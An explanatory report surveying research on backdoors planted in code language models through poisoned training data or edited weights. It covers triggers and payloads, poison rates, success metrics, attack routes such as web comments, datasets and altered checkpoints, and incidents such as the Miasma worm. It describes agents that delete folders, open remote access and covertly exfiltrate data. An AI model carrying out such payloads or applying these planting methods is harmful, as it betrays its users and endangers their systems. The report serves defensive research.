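# Training-time backdoors that make language models produce malicious code

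## What is a backdoor that makes a language model write malicious code?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a file path or a coding style. When it is present, the model produces an output the attacker chose beforehand, called the payload. Otherwise, the model works as its users expect. The payloads covered here are code with a security vulnerability, code that does damage when it runs, and commands that delete files or give an outsider access to the machine.

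Programmers use language models mainly as autocomplete tools and coding agents. An autocomplete tool suggests the next few lines, which the programmer accepts or rejects. A coding agent reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps, often with nobody checking each one. The same backdoor can do much more in an agent than in an autocomplete tool, so it matters which of the two a study tested.

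### How a model learns a hidden rule

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus some code that does arithmetic with them. It takes in text as tokens, which are short chunks often only a few characters long, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During training, the model predicts the next token of a real text, a formula measures how wrong the prediction was, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe this process as assigning blame, repeated for trillions of tokens.

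Source code is text, so a model learns to program in the same way. After training on enough files that open a database connection, it gives a high probability to the lines that usually come next. The training procedure doesn't check whether those lines are good practice.

Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) describes two stages of training. Pretraining uses a huge amount of text to produce a model that can continue almost any text, "much like a sophisticated autocomplete feature". Post-training then turns that model into a useful assistant or agent, using example answers, human ratings and, for agents, practice tasks that a program can grade. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes pretraining data as plentiful but low quality, and the example answers that follow as scarce but high quality. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples.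 All of these change the model's weights, whereas a prompt leaves them unchanged and affects only the conversation it is used in.

Training examples can teach a model a rule with an exception. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless case, in which a small model is trained on questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?", with a wrong guess added by the user. In a fraction of the examples, the prompt starts with a short fixed phrase and the training answer agrees with the guess. In the others, the phrase is absent and the training answer is correct. When such a backdoor works, the trained model agrees with the wrong guess on nearly every prompt that includes the phrase. Without the phrase, it still corrects the user, and its accuracy stays where it was, at about 88% in Khilar's models.

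The model learns to link the wrong answers to the phrase, rather than getting worse at everything, because only the phrase distinguishes the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Training pushes the weights towards right answers on the clean examples and wrong answers on the poisoned ones. A model that treated both sets alike would make errors on one of them, and each error would lead to another correction of the weights. Weights that respond to the phrase reduce the error on both sets. Models learn harmless exceptions by the same process, for instance that "mouse" appears near different words in a text about computers. The backdoors in this report use programming requests in place of the quiz questions and insecure code in place of the wrong answers.

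Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoored coding agents, write the attacker's goal as two conditions. Let f₀ be the model before the tampering and f the model after it. Let x be an ordinary input and τ(x) the same input with the trigger in it. Then the attacker wants:

- f(x) ≈ f₀(x), so that nothing changes without the trigger;
- f(τ(x)) = the payload.

Real models meet both conditions only roughly. On the first, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, poisoned between 1% and 10% of the training examples for a model that summarises code, and its score on clean data changed by less than 10%. The agents in *Kerkoporta* lost more performance. The smaller one fell from 42.9% to 38.1% on a standard set of software repair tasks, and needed further training to recover part of the loss. On the second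 condition, Microsoft reported in a February 2026 post about backdoors in language models that fragments and corrupted versions of a trigger can often activate the backdoor too.

An attacker can get the poisoned pairs into training in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters examples in data that somebody else will train on, and never touches the model. In model poisoning, the attacker trains the backdoor into a model directly and then distributes the weights. Model poisoning has become easier because many capable models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, calls data poisoning the most common method in the literature and notes that it can happen in pretraining as well as in later stages. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More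 Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets aside direct tampering with weights as hard to do in practice, since it requires access to the inside of the model. That is a fair point about attacks on another company's model, but attackers who publish their own model already have this access.

### What the payload can do

The mildest payload is insecure code, which has a weakness that an attacker could exploit later. Le and colleagues mention a trigger, placed in a function's written description, that leads the model to write code disabling the check of a server's security certificate. The program still runs and may well pass its tests, but someone who can intercept its traffic can pose as the server. Harm occurs only if a developer accepts the suggestion, reviewers miss it, the program goes into use, and the attacker finds it there. But programmers also make this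 mistake themselves, so a planted weakness looks like ordinary carelessness.

Malicious code causes harm directly when it runs. For example, a routine might copy stored passwords to an outside server each time the program starts. The attacker does not have to exploit anything later, but someone still has to run the program, and a reviewer who notices the routine will find it hard to explain as an honest mistake.

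A coding agent can remove even that last human step. The model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its context, tells it which tools it may use and carries out its actions. The model emits a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness parses the request, executes it, often with all the user's permissions, and returns the result to the model, which then picks its next action. The harness handles a planted command the same way as a legitimate one. Syros and colleagues tested three such payloads: one deletes the working folder, one leaks the commands that run in the user's terminal, and one lets the attacker connect to the machine. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a command that fetches a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, which updates the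 attack without changing the command in the weights.

This ranking is based on how directly the model's output causes harm. It is less useful for judging the size of the harm, since one skipped check in a bank's login system could do far more damage than one deleted folder. It is also a poor guide to how hard each backdoor is to plant. A fixed command is a single string that the model can memorise, whereas good malicious code has to suit the program it goes into. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor that tailors hidden flaws to each codebase would survive later training as well as their fixed command did.

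### Malware in a model file, and malicious text in a prompt

People may also take an "infected" model to mean one whose file contains a virus, which is a real but separate danger. Many models are saved in pickle, Python's own format for storing objects, and a pickle file can call arbitrary functions while the computer unpacks it. *PickleBall* (2025), a study of how to load such files safely, reports that repositories with pickle models are downloaded over 2.1 billion times a month from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. Researchers have found malicious files there that steal credentials or open a remote connection. The malicious code runs when someone loads the model, so nobody has to type a trigger, and the model itself could be useless.

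A backdoor in a model's weights contains no code. It consists of numbers that differ somewhat from what they would otherwise have been, so a file in a safe format can carry it, and loading the model runs nothing malicious. Microsoft describes the backdoor as a "conditional instruction" that the model has learned. It treats malware scanning as the first line of defence against tampered code but not against tampered weights, for which it has built a different kind of scanner.

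Prompt injection differs from both. The attacker places instructions in text that a model will read, for the model to follow, and the weights can be clean. NIST traces the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, so a model can treat text in a web page or a code comment as instructions. Retrieval-augmented code generation, in which a system fetches documents or code to help with each request, gives the attacker an obvious place to leave such text. Deleting the text ends the attack, whereas a backdoor remains in every copy of the weights.

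A backdoor trigger is easy to confuse with a prompt injection, because both can reach the model inside a document. An injected instruction can work on a model that nobody has tampered with, but a trigger works only on a model that has learned to respond to it. Hu and colleagues put one of their triggers, a run of rare characters that contained no instruction, into harmless shell tasks as part of a pasted chat message or log excerpt. Models trained on clean data never produced the payload when given the same prompts.

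### How researchers measure a backdoor

In a hypothetical test, a researcher gives a suspect model 200 requests that contain the trigger, and the payload appears in 150 of the answers. The attack success rate is 150/200, or 75%. The researcher then gives the model 1,000 requests without the trigger, and the payload appears in 2 of the answers. The false-trigger rate is 2/1,000, or 0.2%.

That second figure, a false-trigger rate of 0.2%, would probably ruin the attack. Suppose that one request in 10,000 carries the trigger. Out of a million requests, 100 have the trigger and about 75 of those produce the payload. The other 999,900 produce it about 2,000 times by accident. Users would see about 27 misfires for every hit, and one of them would soon question the output. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore needs a false-trigger rate far below 0.2%. Testing 1,000 clean prompts is not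 enough to establish such a rate, because even with no misfires the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. Averages can also mislead. In one of the setups in *Kerkoporta*, the false-trigger rate averaged 5% over five code repositories, but all the misfires came from a single repository, where the rate was 25%.

Studies also differ in what they count as success. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), which deals with code completion, measures the share of target prompts for which the model generates the code the attacker wanted. Syros and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the command runs and has its intended effect. They separately report how often the model emits the command, and in one case the rates were 41.3% for emission and 32.7% for success. Hu and colleagues count any output that contains the command, though they had another model judge a sample of these commands,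 and it rated most of them as fit to run.

The poison rate, meaning poisoned data as a share of the training data, is worse in this respect because it is calculated against different totals. Hu and colleagues' 0.1% is a share of the pretraining corpus. In *Kerkoporta*, a rate of 50% means one poisoned example for every two in the original clean set, and since the researchers added further clean examples, the poison made up only 25% of the final mix. The rate also doesn't show the number of poisoned examples, which matters in its own right. Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor in a code-summarising model with 20 poisoned examples out of 454,451, or 0.004% of the data. One person could write 20 examples in an afternoon.

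A backdoor's measured success rate also depends on the test inputs. Researchers can test on held-out tasks from the collection that supplied the training data (in-distribution testing) or on inputs from elsewhere (out-of-distribution testing). Syros and colleagues did both, and for the out-of-distribution test they inserted the trigger into five popular open-source repositories. At a poison rate of 25% relative to the clean data, the larger of their two models carried out the deletion payload in 100% of in-distribution trials and 49.2% of out-of-distribution trials. The lower figure is the better guide to real use, since victims' tasks do not come from the attacker's training set.

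The number of attempts can distort a comparison more than any of this. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce the payload on one try and not on the next. Pass@k is the share of prompts on which at least one of k attempts produces the payload. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5%, a paper that makes one attempt per prompt could report 5%, while a paper that makes 32 could report about 81% for the same backdoored model.

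Nor can a reader use the formula to convert one measure into the other, because prompts differ. Some set off a backdoor almost every time and others almost never. If one prompt in twenty always worked and the rest never did, the average would be 5% per attempt and Pass@32 would also be 5%. Hu and colleagues report both measures for their models, which allows a check of the formula against real results:

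| Model size and trigger | Pass@1 | Pass@32 if every attempt had the same independent chance | Pass@32 as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, ordinary file path | 50.9% | over 99.9% | 92.7% |
| 1.7 billion weights, ordinary file path | 10.9% | 97.5% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion weights, rare characters | 1.8% | 44% | 10.5% |

Each measured figure is an average over three training runs with quite different results, which accounts for some of the gap. Even so, the formula's predictions are much too high in the lower two rows.

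The better measure depends on whose risk is in question. Hu and colleagues defend Pass@32 by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger across many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. Pass@1 measures the risk to a single user whose agent encounters the trigger once.

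## Who could plant one, and has it happened outside research?

An attacker can plant a backdoor by getting outside material into a model's training or by changing the weights afterwards. The access required ranges from an internet connection to a job at the company that trains the model. In the table below, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights.

| Point of entry | What the attacker needs | What the developer could inspect | What a user could inspect |
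|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text and code repositories | The ability to post a comment, edit a page or publish code | The whole corpus in principle, a tiny sample in practice | Nothing, unless the developer publishes its data |
| Third-party fine-tuning dataset | The ability to publish a dataset or add examples to one | Every example, though a planted one may look ordinary | Nothing, unless the developer names the dataset |
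| Published checkpoint | An open-weight model, some computing power and a place to upload the result | The altered copy, if someone draws attention to it | The weights, but rarely the training examples |
| Insider at a developer | Permission to change training data, training code or stored weights | Everything, if its records are out of the insider's reach | Only the outputs, if the model is closed |

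### Comments on other people's web pages

Pretraining corpora consist largely of web pages, and strangers can write on many of them. Earlier research on this route concentrated on a few well-known sources. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024, for example, that an attacker could edit Wikipedia or buy up web addresses that a dataset still pointed to. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at comment sections instead and estimated how often a planted comment would get all the way into the training data. They multiplied three probabilities:

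P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters) ≈ 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies nearly all of Dolma 3, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced the real comments in saved copies of such pages with planted questions and answers, averaging about 37 words. Dolma 3's text-extraction program kept 71.9% of these. Its filters for formatting, language and quality then removed most of the remaining pages, and 5.5% got through. The planted text caused little of this loss, since pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%.

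The result is 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia. That comparison slightly overstates what an attacker could do, because reaching 0.13% would require commenting on every page that has a comment section. The number of documents an attack needs is a better measure. Anthropic and its research partners found that about 250 poisoned documents could teach a model to produce gibberish in response to a trigger. An ordinary spam operation could get that many into the corpus. At 0.13%, it would have to try about 190,000 pages picked at random, of which only about 6,500 would have comment sections.

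The researchers posted comments only on their own local installations of WordPress, not on live sites. WordPress runs 85% of the comment-bearing pages, and its default settings let anonymous comments through. The 3.4% is probably too high, because real sites often have spam filters and moderators that can't be detected from a saved page. The filtering figure also comes from a single corpus, and commercial developers may filter differently. Third-party text in automated adverts never reached the corpus, because Common Crawl saves a page before its adverts load.

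An attacker who gets text into the corpus also needs it to change the model's behaviour. To test this, the researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The test involved no trigger and no code. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After further training on clean chat and safety examples, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after that training, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

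There is good evidence that strangers can get text into a pretraining corpus, but much weaker evidence that comments of this kind would still influence a finished assistant. A backdoor may last better than a general preference, as the fixed command that Hu and colleagues planted did. But some developers have a model paraphrase web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing removed the more artificial kinds of poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies. Paraphrasing would presumably disrupt an attack that relies on exact strings of code more than one that spreads opinions.

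None of these figures apply to code repositories, where anyone can publish whole files under their own name and developers use different filters. When a developer publishes a corpus and its filters, outsiders can look for poison, but attackers can also study the filters in advance. The table leaves out this risk, which Graf and colleagues mention for open-data models. They add that it may be easier to saturate the web's text in a language with fewer speakers online.

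### Datasets that developers download

Developers often fine-tune models on datasets that other people have compiled. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes how an attacker could exploit this by contributing poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers already trust. The attacker doesn't have to get the examples past a web crawler and can write them in the exact format used for training.

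Here the developer could read the data, but whether that would help depends on how much poison there is and what it looks like. A reviewer who read 1,000 random examples from the dataset that Wang and colleagues poisoned would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the 20 planted ones, and would then have had to recognise it. Insecure code is hard to recognise as a payload. A command that downloads and runs a stranger's script stands out more, and a simple search might find it.

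Microsoft security researchers warned about this route on November 12, 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on the victim's machine. Blake Bullwinkel, a co-author, also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which measured such attacks against two coding agents. The warning treats datasets and checkpoints together, which makes sense from the victim's side. A company that fine-tunes its own agent on a poisoned dataset ends up with much the same thing as one that downloads an already poisoned agent, although only the company that did the fine-tuning ever had the poisoned examples on its own disks.

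### Altered copies of open models

An attacker who starts from an open-weight model does not have to get poisoned data past anyone. Several people demonstrated this in 2026, some in much more detail than others.

Security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear carried out the cheapest demonstration in July. Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* that it took about an hour and cost less than $100. Antipov (2026) describes the method in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, an article on a Russian security news site. Paxton-Fear first trained a model to change its coding style, and found that it kept the new style even when told to go back. She then trained it on ten examples, after which it regularly wrote code with a vulnerability that could let an attacker run commands remotely, even for new requests and in subject areas the examples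 had not covered. She also found that larger models were easier to alter than smaller ones.

Antipov calls the result a backdoor but names no trigger, and a model that writes vulnerable code whatever the subject may have learned to do so without one. That would still harm users, but it would be much easier to catch, because any routine security test of the model's output should reveal it. The account also omits the model's name and the success rate, so the experiment is better evidence about cost than about reliability or stealth.

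Two other demonstrations clearly had a condition attached. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, altered five open-weight models to insert malicious code when working on particular codebases and behave normally elsewhere. Mada calls the process "alarmingly simple and reliable", and because the five models have different architectures, the result is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one model family. Antipov also describes a model made by David Kaplan, who leads AI security at Origin. When working on drug development, it used the email tool it had been given to steal data without telling the user. Origin points out that an attacker can put a backdoor in an adapter instead of distributing a full model. Adapters are small files of weight changes that many people download to add to a model they already have.

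In October the security company Pillar Security published Ariel Fogel's BadEngram, whose title calls it "a new attack surface" in open-weight models. The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) is a news item that an AI assistant drafted from the company's announcement. The item is a lead on another possible weakness, but it would be unwise to draw conclusions about reliability from it.

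In November, Zeng, Severi and colleagues reported much firmer numbers in *Lazare, veni foras* for Lazarus, a method that needs no retraining. They edited fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside the network, in models built to work as agents. With Nemotron-Terminal-8B, which has 8 billion weights, the payload appeared in at least 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the harmless sessions they tried. The method worked less well on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, where the success rate ranged from 51% to 83.7% depending on how many example sessions the researchers used to prepare the edit.

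Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, autonomously discovered the core idea behind this precise edit in February 2026. Specialists still built and tested the method, so this doesn't mean anyone could do it. It does suggest that attackers' lack of expertise will protect models less as agents improve.

Before running a downloaded model, a user can sometimes compare its weights with the original developer's. A difference would show that somebody had changed the weights but not what the change does, since harmless fine-tuning also alters them. If the first publisher planted the backdoor, there is no clean copy to compare with. The user can also test the model, but ordinary tests rarely include a trigger that only the attacker knows.

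### Somebody on the inside

An employee with the right permissions could use any of these methods on the developer's own model, by adding examples to a trusted dataset, changing the code that selects training data, or editing the finished weights. Zeng and colleagues therefore include internally developed models among those at risk, and recommend auditing weights before deployment and monitoring them for later changes. Because an insider could edit the weights after training, a log of training runs wouldn't be enough to catch them. The developer would also need a record of every change to the stored weights, kept where the insider couldn't alter it.

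Outsiders who steal an employee's access would be in the same position. The researcher Dave Banerjee describes a hypothetical scenario, set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence tampers with an American coding model to reach the software it writes, instead of breaking into thousands of codebases one by one. A state might do this because one backdoor in a popular coding model could reach more software than years of separate break-ins. Customers of a closed model would have little chance of finding the backdoor, because they can examine what the model writes for them but not its weights or training data.

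### Has anyone found one in a model people use?

There is no confirmed public case of a deliberately planted backdoor in a widely used language model. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain*, published in July 2026 by the code security company Semgrep, found "no public evidence" that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. In November, Microsoft said it had not seen the Lazarus technique used in the wild (Kobie, 2026, *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*). The malicious files on Hugging Face are real attacks, but they carry ordinary malware, not trained backdoors.

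DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, is the nearest thing to a candidate for a backdoor outside research. The security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that the model wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, CrowdStrike tested 50 coding tasks in 121 wordings each and ran every wording five times, for 30,250 runs in all. The team scored every answer from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

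CrowdStrike found vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained none of the sensitive terms. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, as VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. The 50% in the headline is an upper figure for the relative increase.

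This would be a poor backdoor, because the payload appears in nearly a fifth of the cases where it shouldn't and is missing from almost three-quarters of those where it should appear. That alone doesn't rule out intent, since an attacker who wanted deniability might also aim for a small shift. But CrowdStrike did not find evidence of intent, and in a passage quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, it says it "seems unlikely that they trained their models to specifically produce insecure code". It suggests instead that training the model to respect the party's values may have unintentionally led it to associate certain names with negative behaviour in general. This would be an example of what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in areas the training didn't cover.

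The refusals fit that explanation fairly well. VentureBeat reports that the model refused 45% of coding requests connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, even though it had already planned a valid answer in its written reasoning. That looks like political censorship extending to programming requests, since someone trying to get vulnerable code into Falun Gong's software would want the model to answer.

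Lists of AI incidents don't establish whether anyone has planted such a backdoor outside research. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) records a September 2025 CrowdStrike experiment in which the quality of the model's code varied with the political or regional identity of the people it was for. The OECD's monitor classified this as an incident because insecure code could cause harm. The entry is evidence that the model's behaviour varied, but not that anyone had attacked it.

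### Why the lack of cases is weak evidence

A lack of reports is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed a backdoor and reported it. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers had planted ten backdoors in popular models, and that each had an independent 5% chance of being discovered and reported in a given year. The chance of no reports that year would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

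The real chance of discovery is probably low. Microsoft notes that a backdoored model gives little hint of the backdoor in everyday use. Semgrep argues that a suspicious buyer can take ordinary software apart and work out what it does, but nobody can yet do that reliably with a model's weights. Outside auditors often lack the training data too. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests detection methods with a defender who has the weights and even knows what the attacker wanted, but has never seen the training data.

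Insecure code is also hard to trace to a backdoor because even a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 writes vulnerable code in 19% of ordinary cases. A developer who finds one more vulnerable function will fix it and move on. To suspect a backdoor, someone would have to notice that the flaws cluster around a particular phrase or customer. CrowdStrike needed thousands of controlled runs to see such a pattern, even though it already had an idea of which words to try.

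A backdoor that deletes folders would be noticed the first few times it fired, so the lack of reports is decent evidence that nobody has triggered one widely in a popular agent. It is much weaker evidence against a backdoor that produces insecure code in response to a rare trigger. It is no evidence against a backdoor whose trigger hasn't occurred yet, because there would be nothing to report. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, gives a date change as an example of such a trigger (quoted by Kobie).

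flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects that unreadable weights are the wrong thing to worry about. On this view the real gap is in provenance: where a model came from, whether someone else could reproduce its training, and whether a user could tell if the file had changed. This is partly a difference of emphasis, because Semgrep also asks for provenance and independent audits. Better records would certainly expose a swapped or edited checkpoint. They would do less about poisoned web text, since a developer can keep a perfect record of a training run without knowing that 250 of its documents were hostile.

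### The Miasma worm took an easier route

No backdoor in a model's weights has come to light outside research, but attackers have reached users of coding agents in other ways. In June 2026, self-replicating malware called Miasma spread through software packages and code repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* analyses an attack on five GitHub repositories. The attacker pushed a change that looked like a routine dependency update but instead planted a program and set five developer tools, including Claude Code, to run it automatically.

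In the case Forkast describes, the attacker used a contributor's compromised account to plant five files aimed at four coding agents in a Microsoft project called durabletask. A coding tool reads configuration files from the project folder when it starts, and Forkast explains that these take effect before the agent processes the user's request. The attack therefore did not require a backdoored model, or any trigger beyond a programmer opening the project.

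ComplexDiscovery's *When the worm targets the assistant* reports that GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations on June 5, after the worm compromised durabletask a second time. The threat intelligence company Dataminr also counts 32 packages from Red Hat and 57 others. On June 9 someone released what they claimed was the worm's full source code, with payloads for 15 coding agents.

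Planting files let the Miasma attacker start sooner than a backdoor would have, with no model to train and no need to wait for a developer to collect poisoned data. The same files could also work whichever model the victim used. But the attack was short-lived, since the files sat in public repositories where researchers could read them, and GitHub could cut off access by disabling the repositories. Attackers' preference for easy methods may partly explain why Miasma is on the public record and no backdoor is. Another reason is surely that planted files are much easier to find.

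## Can poisoned training data make a code model suggest insecure code?

Yes, in experiments since 2020, researchers have used poisoned training data to make code models suggest insecure code, at first with small autocomplete models and by 2026 with a model of 70 billion parameters. Success rates range from 0% to 100%, depending largely on which weakness the attacker wants and whether the attacker trains the model directly or can only slip files into someone else's training data. All the results below concern code that a programmer still has to accept, not commands that a coding agent runs.

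### The first attacks on autocomplete

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, which appeared at a security conference the following year, attacked two kinds of autocomplete model. One followed the design of Pythia, a system behind Microsoft's Visual Studio editor that predicts only the attributes of an object, such as the functions belonging to a module. The other used GPT-2, a language model with over 100 million weights that can predict any token. The researchers trained both on Python code from 2,800 popular GitHub repositories, and tried to get three bad suggestions out of them:

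- **ECB encryption mode.** It encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks come out identical and patterns in the original show through.
- **SSLv3.** This is an obsolete version of the protocol that protects web connections, and it lets someone who intercepts the traffic steal login details.
- **Too few iterations when turning a password into a key.** The usual advice is at least 1,000. With far fewer, guessing the password becomes cheap.

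Programmers make all three mistakes without any help. Pythia could learn only the first two, since it doesn't predict numbers.

The attacker in this study does not tamper with the victim's editor, so the trigger has to be something the victim types anyway. In an attack on all users, the trigger is the point in the code where someone has to choose a setting such as an encryption mode. This hardly counts as a backdoor, because it affects everybody who reaches that point. In an attack on one repository, the file must also contain something specific to that project, such as the name of one of its modules or a standard line at the top of its files. The poisoned examples use the insecure choice in files with that feature and the secure choice in files without it.

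Before the attack, the GPT-2 model never gave ECB as its top suggestion. After an attack on all users it did so 100% of the time. After an attack on one repository, the rate rose from 0% to 73% in that repository and stayed at 0.3% elsewhere. These are the best-known numbers from the paper, and they come from model poisoning. Schuster and colleagues also tested an attacker who could only add files to the training data. This table gives how often the insecure option became the GPT-2 model's top suggestion in the attacks on single repositories:

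| Insecure suggestion | Attacker trains the model: chosen repository | Attacker trains the model: elsewhere | Attacker only adds files: chosen repository | Attacker only adds files: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 73.6% | 0.3% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| SSLv3 | 69.6% | 0.8% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| Too few iterations | 71.5% | 0.1% | 37.7% | 25.4% |

Adding files to the training data made the model suggest insecure code, but did not reliably limit those suggestions to a chosen target. An attack on one company would also have produced the insecure suggestion in about a quarter of the relevant files elsewhere, giving many more people a chance to notice it. When the attack had no specific target, adding files worked nearly as well as training the model directly, and succeeded at rates of 100%, 90.5% and 77.4% for the three weaknesses.

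Pythia's results for ECB were almost the opposite of the other model's, although both models were trained on the same repositories and attacked for the same purpose. Poisoned files never made ECB Pythia's top suggestion, but they made SSLv3 its top suggestion 96.7% of the time in the chosen repositories and 11.7% of the time elsewhere.

The percentages apply only where a programmer is making the choice that the attack targets. The researchers created most of these places by inserting a suitable line into real files, and for the first two weaknesses they limited the model to the options that were valid there. Only 2% of repositories in their training data selected a mode for AES, the standard encryption method, so most users would never encounter the ECB attack. GPT-2 had also already learned ECB from ordinary code and ranked it among its top five suggestions in every test before the attack,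 so the poison only had to move it up the list.

The attacks on all users took about 800 files containing the insecure choice, and the file-only attacks on single repositories used 6,000 files each, half of them showing the secure choice. Developers then have to include those files in a training set. They often select repositories by GitHub stars, which are a kind of public bookmark. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025) put the price of a fake star at around $2 and one threshold for inclusion at 600 stars, for a total of about $1,200. They also name several code datasets that have no such threshold.

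### How much poison it takes

Schuster and colleagues' files contained the insecure code openly, so anyone who scanned the training data for that code would have found it. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) compared that approach with two less visible ones on a model with 350 million weights. They poisoned 0.2% of the fine-tuning data, tested four weaknesses, and measured how often at least one of ten suggestions for a relevant prompt was insecure. This happened on 41.88% of prompts with the original approach, 41.25% with the first new one, and 20.42% with the least visible one, which therefore worked about half as often as the original. With 50 suggestions per prompt, the figures rose to 56.88%, 54.58% and 38.54%.

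Counting a prompt as a success if any of several suggestions is insecure makes an attack look stronger than it would to a programmer who reads only one suggestion. In one of Rubel and colleagues' own attacks, 79% of prompts produced at least one insecure suggestion in ten tries, but only 41% of the individual suggestions were insecure.

In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented CodeBreaker, an attack that used a language model to disguise vulnerable code from security scanners.

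None of this shows how little poisoned data is enough. The most careful work on that question is Wang and colleagues' study of code-summarising models, in which the payload was a fixed English sentence. A fixed sentence is easier to learn than a flaw that has to fit the surrounding program, so their success rates don't carry over to insecure code. The low threshold they found is still informative. With 10,000 training examples, success went from 0% to over 80% in nearly every setup as the number of poisoned examples rose from three to nine.

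The poison rate needed also depended on the size of the training set. A rate of 0.01% did nothing when it meant one example in 10,000, but it worked when it meant 20 in 200,000. The well-publicised case of 20 examples in the full set of 454,451 gave success rates between 0% and 14.1%, so the backdoor usually failed. Success also depended on how many examples went into each weight update. Most tests used one, and when the researchers averaged over 32 instead, mean success at a poison rate of 0.1% fell from over 80% to under 5%.

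At poison rates of 0.5% to 1%, the backdoors fired on more than 99% of triggered inputs and, in most setups, on fewer than 0.1% of clean ones. Among the results for two of the models, the highest rate of firing on clean inputs was 1.2%, when 10% of the data was poisoned and the trigger was worded differently in each example. A varying trigger is harder for a person to spot, but also harder for the model to distinguish from ordinary code.

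### Triggers that the victim's files already contain

Rubel and colleagues describe most of these attacks as having two parts. The first is a trigger, a pattern that already occurs in the victims' files, and the second is a rule the model learns for getting from the trigger to the insecure suggestion. The attack by Schuster and colleagues has only the first part. TrojanPuzzle uses the simplest possible rule, which limits it to weaknesses whose code shares a word with the trigger. Rubel and colleagues could find a suitable trigger for only three of the seven weaknesses they studied. Their own rule is more flexible and can pair any trigger with any weakness, so the attacker can choose the victims before choosing the weakness.

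For the flexible version, the trigger was a licence notice found in 0.13% of the training files. They fine-tuned three sizes of CodeGen, an open-weight code model, on data that was 2% poisoned. For most weaknesses, they then collected ten suggestions for each of 120 prompts, once with the notice and once without. The table shows the share of individual suggestions that were insecure, first without the trigger and then with it.

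| Weakness | 350 million weights | 2 billion weights | 6 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (outsiders can read private files) | 7% → 64% | 7% → 77% | 6% → 73% |
| ECB encryption mode | 5% → 57% | 9% → 69% | 12% → 13% |
| Unsafe loading of data files | 5% → 41% | 3% → 14% | 1% → 12% |
| Skipped certificate check | 5% → 17% | 4% → 15% | 11% → 22% |
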